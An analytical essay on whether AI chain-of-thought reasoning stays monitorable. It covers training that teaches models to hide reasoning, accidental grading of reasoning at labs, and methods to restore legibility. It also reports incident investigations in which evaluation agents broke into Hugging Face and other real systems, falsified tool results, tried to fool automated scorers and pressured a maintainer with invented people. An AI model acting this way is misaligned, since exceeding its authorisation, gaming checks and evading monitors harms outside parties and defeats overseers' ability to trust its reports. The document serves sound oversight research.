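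*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) first reported spillover. In response, the safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the hack needed little or no reasoning and that the experiment used a single task. The later paper uses more tasks, but its shortcuts, copying a value from a file or a hint, still take little thought. The LessWrong summary includes this limitation. The models left out reasoning they didn't need to write down, or said they had used one method when they had clearly used another. These results don't contradict the finding that models struggle to hide reasoning they need.

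Hiding can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. In another set of experiments, Qwen3-4B learned to hack while avoiding a monitor of its chain of thought. It also hacked on tasks it had not trained on, including medical questions that tested for flattery, and the monitor still caught almost nothing. Supervising only the answers also produced hiding that generalised. The published graphs for the monitored model show the clearest of four runs, so the typical effect may be weaker.

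Spillover matters most when a developer penalises answers for what an overseer wants to find in the reasoning. If the overseer is looking for rigged tests, a penalty on rude answers might hide very little evidence, but a penalty on answers that admit to rigging a test could hide a great deal. A developer might introduce the second penalty without noticing, by using a grader that gives higher scores to answers reporting clean success.

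### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Laboratory experiments usually apply the training pressure to every attempt. Two companies accidentally applied it to some attempts while training large models, and those cases show what happens when the pressure is lower.

Redwood Research recounts that a technical error at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error was confined to tasks with graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and technical problems. A separate, earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6 samples, mostly near the end of training. The exposure in the earlier Opus 4 apparently resulted from unclear priorities about whether to protect the chain of thought at all.

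The grader could see the exposed text but may not have reacted to it. No unexposed version of these models is available for comparison, so the effect of the grading errors is hard to determine. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. But he doesn't think the grading errors were the main cause. Claude doesn't strongly separate its thinking from its answer and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so pressure on answers probably reaches the reasoning too. If that is right, this spillover had a larger effect than the grading errors.

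The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all inputs contained a chain of thought, the chance that none of the 100 examples did would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. To catch that one, a developer can change only the chain of thought in many stored attempts and see whether the reward changes.

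OpenAI built an automated system to look for past training runs that had accidentally graded a model's chain of thought, and found some. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that the mistake had affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading chains of thought because it expects that enough pressure would damage monitorability.

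OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. First, it compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Second, the monitorability score developed by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning model on the list, where the comparison would have been most useful.

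### How a small dose could remove a rare admission

OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an outside group, and answered its most important questions in the final text. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about statements so rare that neither test would detect their loss.

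The review illustrates this with a hypothetical model that has misaligned goals, such as seeking power, and mentions them in 0.1% of its attempts. OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the grader lowers the reward whenever it sees such a statement, and behaves normally otherwise. The share of attempts that receive the penalty is:

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

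That is 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints a figure ten times higher, which overstates the model's exposure to the penalty. The absolute number could still be substantial. The reviewer guesses that the training run might have contained ten trillion tokens, and 1.5 in 100,000 of those would be 150 million. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would have received the penalty about 15,000 times. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

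The result of an ordinary test would barely change if the model stopped making these statements. About ten of them would appear in 10,000 test transcripts before the training and none after it, so an average over all the transcripts would move by at most 0.1 percentage points. Reading transcripts works better, but an auditor would have to read many of them. If the model still made the statement in 0.1% of attempts, it would take about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Finding none in 500 would be only weak evidence that the model had stopped.

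OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer puts the chance that the grading made the models suppress such statements at perhaps 3%. If it did, a monitor could probably still catch harmful actions, because the model's reasoning about them would be intact. But researchers would have lost a warning that the model had dangerous goals, and that loss would matter more to an auditor deciding whether to allow the model's release than to a monitor.

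The comparison of graders has a similar blind spot. Two graders without access might disagree 3% of the time merely because their prompts differ. A grader that let the chain of thought change its verdict 1% of the time could go unnoticed against that background. To estimate how much this matters, the reviewer assumes that a weak influence on many attempts does about as much as a full influence on few:

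equivalent dose ≈ graded attempts × (spread in reward due to the chain of thought / total spread in reward)

If the chain of thought accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in reward, a billion graded attempts would change the text about as much as 100,000 attempts in which nothing else affected the reward. The reviewer assumes this proportionality and says no strong evidence contradicts it. OpenAI could help outsiders bound the training pressure by publishing the chain of thought's share of that spread, without disclosing the size of the run.

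OpenAI's best counter-evidence comes from experiments in which it deliberately trained models to change properties of their chains of thought, such as how confident they sounded. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change these properties, even though all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had received. The reviewer finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. But training may remove rare statements of misaligned tendencies more easily than it changes a model's general tone, and the reviewer asked for experiments on such statements.

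That seems the right next test, and it would cost much less than training a leading model. Researchers could give a model a harmless habit that it mentions in one attempt in a thousand, penalise the mentions at several doses, and count how many penalties it takes to stop them. Until then, the accidents are good evidence that light grading leaves common kinds of evidence largely intact, but weak evidence about its effect on rare kinds. The review also warns that spillover from answers and training on the outputs of earlier models are plausibly bigger threats to the text than the accidents are.

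### Training on cleaned or inherited traces

OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate outputs from older ones, according to Redwood Research. If training has taught the older model to leave things out, the newer one may copy the omissions. These omissions could be hard to trace because the developer may have discarded or forgotten the training that caused them. Redwood Research says the same could happen at Anthropic if it uses the affected Claude models to write the first reasoning examples for their successors.

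The effect of deliberate cleaning depends on what the developer removes. Suppose an older model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks. It cheats openly in 60, cheats silently in 5 and works honestly in 935. A new model then learns to imitate perfectly either the full set or a cleaned version of it.

| What the new model imitates | Attempts left | Share that cheat | Share of cheats stated in the text |
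|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 6.5% | 92% |
| Everything except attempts that mention cheating | 940 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Every attempt, with the sentences about cheating deleted | 1,000 | 6.5% | 0% |

Dropping whole attempts greatly reduces the cheating, although the text doesn't mention the little that remains. Deleting only the sentences that state the cheating is much worse, because it turns 60 examples of open cheating into examples that teach the model to cheat without saying so. A search for stated misbehaviour would find none in either version of the cleaned data. Developers who filter training data should therefore judge attempts by their actions as well as their text, and drop the bad ones entirely.

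Real models don't copy perfectly, and there is little direct evidence. OpenAI found that model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, but this is only indirect evidence because the company calls such control an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A commenter on Redwood Research's review suggested that imitating any earlier traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the earlier model hid nothing. The commenter guessed that this matters little when the imitation comes before reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have compared how well a monitor catches misbehaviour in two otherwise identical models, one trained on raw traces and the other on cleaned traces.

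Training on documents can change what a model reveals, even when the documents contain no reasoning to imitate. Haskins and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, on synthetic documents about customer support, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduces the experiment. The documents taught the model to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that reads chains of thought and the threat of shutdown if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody rewarded or penalised the model's text. In the reproduction, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about a faulty product, up from 0.7% before training, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials.

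Ordinary training data may now contain similar material, since AI companies write publicly about how they monitor chains of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that OpenAI overlooked this possibility when it explained the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. The experiment used documents written specifically for it, so it can't show that scattered articles on the web have the same effect.

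The mix of tasks also matters. Some researchers had reported that monitorability rises early in reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this does not always happen and depends strongly on the data, and that varied tasks and instruction-following examples are important. So a developer can't assume that a training recipe that preserved monitorability on one set of tasks will do so on another.

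### Restoring what training removed

If training can remove evidence from the text, it may also be able to restore some. In October 2026 *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposed a separate training stage to do this, which rewards a close tie between the model's reasoning and its output. Anwar and colleagues had earlier combined this reward with a monitor's penalty. The new stage uses the reward alone, without a task reward, a monitor or labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

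To focus on the least informative attempts, one of the new version's two changes caps the reward at the level that three quarters of attempts fall below. Making a chain of thought more informative beyond that level adds no reward, so the average can't improve just because the best chains of thought get better while the worst stay opaque.

The other change guards against a private code. A model could earn the reward by using harmless phrases as signals, so that "check the loop" came to mean "special-case the dates". The researchers limit how far training may change the output that follows a given chain of thought. They measure the change by a quantity called the chi-squared divergence, which in its usual form is:

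divergence = sum over outputs of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

Suppose that after a certain chain of thought, the original model writes a proper fix with probability 0.8 and a hack with probability 0.2. If training shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.04/0.8 + 0.04/0.2, or 0.25. If training reverses the original probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 2.25. The experiments used limits between 0.4 and 1, so the small shift would be allowed and the reversal would be penalized. The model can still write a different chain of thought, as long as the text keeps roughly the same meaning.

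The researchers first tried to repair damage from compression. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer science questions with shorter reasoning, applying the length penalty only when every attempt at a question was correct. A judge model rated the legibility and coverage of the text, and the combined score fell from 3.79 out of 4 to 3.62 after 100 steps and 3.48 after 200. The loss grew steadily over this range, with no sign of a threshold below which the training did no damage. The restoring stage then recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which was not part of the training, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

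This result is the least impressive, because the judge still rated the compressed text highly and a simple reward for longer reasoning did about as well. The judge also scored completeness and clarity, which can rise while a monitor gets worse at catching hacks.

An experiment in repairing a model that had learned to evade a monitor is more informative. The researchers started with a seven-billion-parameter model that hacked most of its programming tasks and almost never revealed it. Hidden tests showed which programs were hacks, and the monitor read only the chain of thought.

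| Model | Hacked | Solved properly | Hacks the monitor caught | Other attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before restoration | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After restoration | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After a reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| After restoration without the limit on divergence | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would miss about 167 hacks instead of about 851. The model rewarded only for length wrote about as much as the restored one, so extra words explain little of the gain in detection. Without the limit on divergence, the monitor caught more hacks but raised five times as many false alarms, and about two thirds of the attempts neither hacked the tests nor solved the problem. The full method still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks, so the restored chain of thought is not reliable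 enough to use alone.

The method did best on the customer-support model. The share of conversations in which the model denied a product defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials. In 1,000 conversations about a faulty product, undetected denials would fall from about 336 to about 17. But the model still denied defects far more often than the original model, which did so in 0.7% of conversations.

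This training can make a model easier to monitor in two ways. The model can keep misbehaving but start to say so, which the researchers call *revelation*, or it can switch to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour, which they call *replacement*. To separate the two in the programming task, they had one version of the model write programs from the other version's chains of thought. The rise in proper solutions came mainly from the new chains of thought, which the old model would also have turned into correct programs, so most of the improvement was replacement. The model had been able to solve these problems all along, but training had steered it towards reasoning that led to hacks.

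Replacement benefits users, but it leaves auditors with less evidence of what the model used to do. A developer who restores a model should keep a copy of the earlier version, because the restored version may no longer show the behaviour that needs explaining.

The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the reasoning became about a tenth shorter. Before training, the model more often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request but did not follow it, which misled the monitor.

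All these models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and most of the tasks end after a single answer. Extending the method to agents would take a lot of computation, because the developer would have to score many alternative continuations at each of many steps. The researchers also don't know whether the gains would last through further training or in a model that actively tries to evade its monitors. If a developer restores a model and then resumes the training that taught it to hide, the hiding may return.

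## What incident investigators learned from unfiltered traces

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which the researchers chose in advance what to look for. Investigators of a real incident start with the damage and must work out what happened and why. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each had to do this after agents in their security tests attacked outsiders' systems, and all three could read the agents' raw traces.

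### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by attacking a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without free access to the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally made so hard that they were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

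On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that all the agents shared. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents got into its production systems and copied private data. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with its cyber safeguards switched off. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

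The investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the raw transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

### What only the reasoning showed

The investigators could have learned a great deal from the messages alone, because agents used them to assign work, share stolen credentials and report results. The chains of thought were most useful for understanding why the agents acted as they did.

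| Question | Actions and messages | Chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents organise the attack? | Assignments, shared files and the order of events | Why individual agents accepted an assignment |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Copies of private data, and many messages about the scorer | Most wanted to learn how the scorer worked |
| Did they know it was out of bounds? | Few direct signs | Many wrote that it was |
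| Whom did they mean to deceive? | False tool results and misleading descriptions of code | Mostly automated checks, rarely people |
| Did they consider warning a human? | No warnings | Three to six agents considered it |

The agents' motive is hard to guess from their actions. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. An investigator with only a log of actions would have seen agents that had the answers, didn't use them and broke into another company.

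The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. For about 60%, the main motive was the scorer. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and a stolen transcript could serve either of the two most common motives. Still, the finding suggests that protecting the answers better would not have removed the motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

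Many agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A filter for unwanted thoughts would probably delete a line like this first. Without it, OpenAI might have concluded that the agents had misunderstood their instructions and responded by making them clearer, which would do little for an agent that already understands them. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness, so they can't tell what share of the agents had it.

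Hesitation was rarer. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but in a log of actions it would look much like an agent that had never noticed the attack. Another found a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It wrote that using the credential would pose huge ethical risks, and it left the machines alone but continued the attack in other ways. Developers need such cases to judge whether safety training had any effect under this pressure, and removing second thoughts from the transcripts would hide them.

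At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. That is somewhat reassuring, but the lack of written plans to deceive people is weak evidence that no agent had one, because models often don't mention what influenced their reasoning, as in the hint experiments.

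The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, which was fortunate for the investigators because the agents had found ways to falsify the record of their actions. A dedicated search found no agent planning to alter its chain of thought to fool the scorer, even though a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen the agents plan to cheat. One agent's reasoning included the question of whether anyone logged its thoughts at all.

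### False entries, gaps and an unreliable reader

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls whose recorded command or result is false. The false calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another, and the agent then wrote excitedly that the substitution had worked. Without that remark in the transcript, the odd result might have looked like a glitch.

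The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. An earlier AI-run search for deception had missed these false entries, which were found only in follow-up work. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors receive a different log or the statement covers a different set of runs.

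Most transcripts also had small gaps. Some ended early, and in others a restart of the agent's working environment had wiped recent activity. To measure what was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that well over 95% of the board's activity came from authors covered by their transcripts, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity itself. The first figure is slightly higher than the sample supports, because one failure in 100 is compatible with about 5% missing.

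Coverage had been much worse on the first two visits, when the investigators had about 285 transcripts that held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had assembled these by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the message board, and the investigators' conclusions changed. They discovered the false tool calls. They also learned, as METR explains, that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work. OpenAI had not cleaned the first set, but selecting transcripts that seemed relevant had still hidden evidence.

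People could not have read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries may be too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They read some passages themselves, but the model had usually picked those passages, so in practice it filtered the raw traces for them. Using a model from another developer and having people read a random sample would have been useful checks.

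Readers of the published report see even less. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased the others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. METR also discloses that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

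### How the evidence compares with the guidance

Ezell and colleagues sort records by which of three kinds of cause they help explain: an agent's design and training, its circumstances, and its own errors. A user's prompt helps explain only the circumstances, and system documentation only the design and training. Reasoning traces are among the few records that help explain all three, as they did in the Hugging Face case. The traces there showed agents accepting assignments from strangers, which one OpenAI researcher linked to training in collaboration. They also showed agents realising that their tasks were impossible and forming a false belief about the scorer.

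The table compares the proposal with what the METR and Redwood Research investigators had.

| Recommended record | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Raw text, with small gaps in most transcripts |
| Actions and tool results | The same coverage, with false entries in about 7% of transcripts |
| Time of each event | Start and end times for each transcript; the investigators reconstructed the rest |
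| The state of the tools | A copy of the message board, made on 20 July |
| Information about training | Interviews, and some details that OpenAI kept out of the published report |
| Access to the model for reruns | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |

The copy of the message board was especially valuable because it did not depend on the agents' own transcripts. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed. The investigators compared the copy with the transcripts to trace messages to their authors, and an investigator who doubts either record can make the same comparison.

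In 2025 researchers reported that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public information fits two explanations. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The visible result is the same in both cases, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators see the reasoning traces as well as the activity logs.

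The lack of access to the model was a more serious gap than the missing times. OpenAI had locked down the research model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could restart an agent from an earlier point, change what it had read, and test whether its stated reason affected what it did.

### When the stated reason is misleading

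Anthropic could rerun its own models, and doing so changed its account of what had happened. In four incidents during cyber evaluations, Claude models had been told in their instructions that they were offline, but they could reach the internet and attacked real systems. On 30 July Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements.

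In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic's researchers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded in its chain of thought that a result came from a real system only three times.

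The researchers then edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, and let the model continue. When they made the edit just before the model committed to its plan, the share of continuations that mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of cases. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when the transcript stated outright that the site was live on the public internet. So the model's belief that it was in a simulation influenced its behaviour less than its reasoning suggested.

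This is a strong reason not to take raw traces at face value, and also one of the clearest examples of a discarded thought that investigators needed. Mythos 5 noticed that a sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real site would not be acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. A filtered transcript that kept only this decision would have supported Anthropic's first account. The discarded doubt shows that the model had considered the danger and dismissed it.

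Anthropic ran its newer monitors, which read chains of thought after the event, on three of the incidents. They caught two but would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because its reasoning also misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. A developer could guard against the problem by having one monitor judge the actions before another reads the model's explanation for them.

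Reruns can also support a model's stated reason for its actions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Two models that attacked real companies therefore needed different remedies, and investigators could not have learned this from the models' actions alone.

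### Warnings that did not stop the agents

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task had also increased in one of those runs. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply.

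Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. Models were often very explicit about such attempts in their chains of thought, so the review could find cases that had been scored as successes. However, the search worked better because OpenAI already knew what to look for.

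Staff had also seen several warnings before the breach:

- **12 May:** an agent posted the earliest message that OpenAI has found, asking others for a missing file.
- **26 May:** around this date, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop.
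- **5 July:** staff found that agents had taken control of the shared software store, and took it offline.
- **7 July:** the evaluations resumed on a rebuilt store, where agents began leaving messages again the next day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages were. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding, not on research runs like these. Keeping the traces therefore did not prevent the attack.

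OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, because OpenAI's chronology puts about 60 hours between the first message on the rebuilt store and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what had happened, and a page is useful only if someone acts on it. Staff had already investigated in June and July without ending the problem. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

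Whether that rule stays in use will depend on false alarms. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to review 200 false alarms. Detection was relatively easy in July because so many agents were discussing the same plan, and catching any one of them early could have exposed the rest. If a monitor missed an agent acting alone, there would be no others whose traces could reveal the plan.

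The attack could also have been caught without reading the reasoning. OpenAI tested a system that reviews tool calls before they run if they need special permission. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. There is therefore much better evidence that the chain of thought was necessary for explaining this incident than for detecting it.

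Keeping the traces at least made the later review possible. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of storing ordinary inputs and outputs for 30 days, and suggest that developers keep logs longer when agents have riskier tools. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach 69 days after the 12 May message, so a strict 30-day limit would have erased the earliest signs. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, but its staff found it only in August, in transcripts that a first scan of about 141,000 had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

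As a remedy, OpenAI plans wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. If those reward models graded the chain of thought, future investigators might no longer find the kind of explicit statements this review relied on. OpenAI's policy against such grading therefore matters to investigators as well as to monitors.

### An incident at a government institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar failure at an organisation that tests models. In late July, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented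 several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The first clue was unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious contribution, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. As at OpenAI, a security tool triggered the investigation, and investigators used the transcripts to help explain what had happened. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now introducing one.

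The transcripts also helped AISI test whether a faulty prompt explained the misbehavior. In some runs, the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause. AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agent knew it was affecting real people, and said it could not be certain. Its researchers have since released Transect, an open-source tool that, according to AISI, helps evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript.

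### How far these cases go

None of these investigations compared conclusions drawn with and without the discarded steps. Researchers could make that comparison with the Hugging Face material by giving one team only the actions and messages, another the clean transcripts, and a third the raw traces. Each team would answer the same questions about motive, awareness and deception, and the researchers would compare the answers, ideally checking them with reruns. The test would also show how often raw traces lead investigators to a confident but wrong conclusion, as they first did at Anthropic.

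The cases are also few and closely related. Mythos 5 was involved in incidents at both Anthropic and AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol in incidents at both OpenAI and AISI. All the incidents took place in cyber evaluations, where the agents were told to break into something and lacked some of their usual safeguards. An agent that rigs a software test during ordinary work might write much less about it in its trace.

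The incidents are also not a random sample of misconduct. They were discovered because agents reached outside systems, which left evidence on networks or in transcripts that investigators could search for internet access. Misconduct confined to a single program would probably not be detected this way. Overseers might need the reasoning most in those cases, but there is no comparable investigation to show what they would find.

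Finally, the July agents wrote down an unusual amount of incriminating information. GPT-6 Astra writes down less, so if agents running on it carried out a similar attack, investigators might have as many transcripts but learn much less about why it happened.
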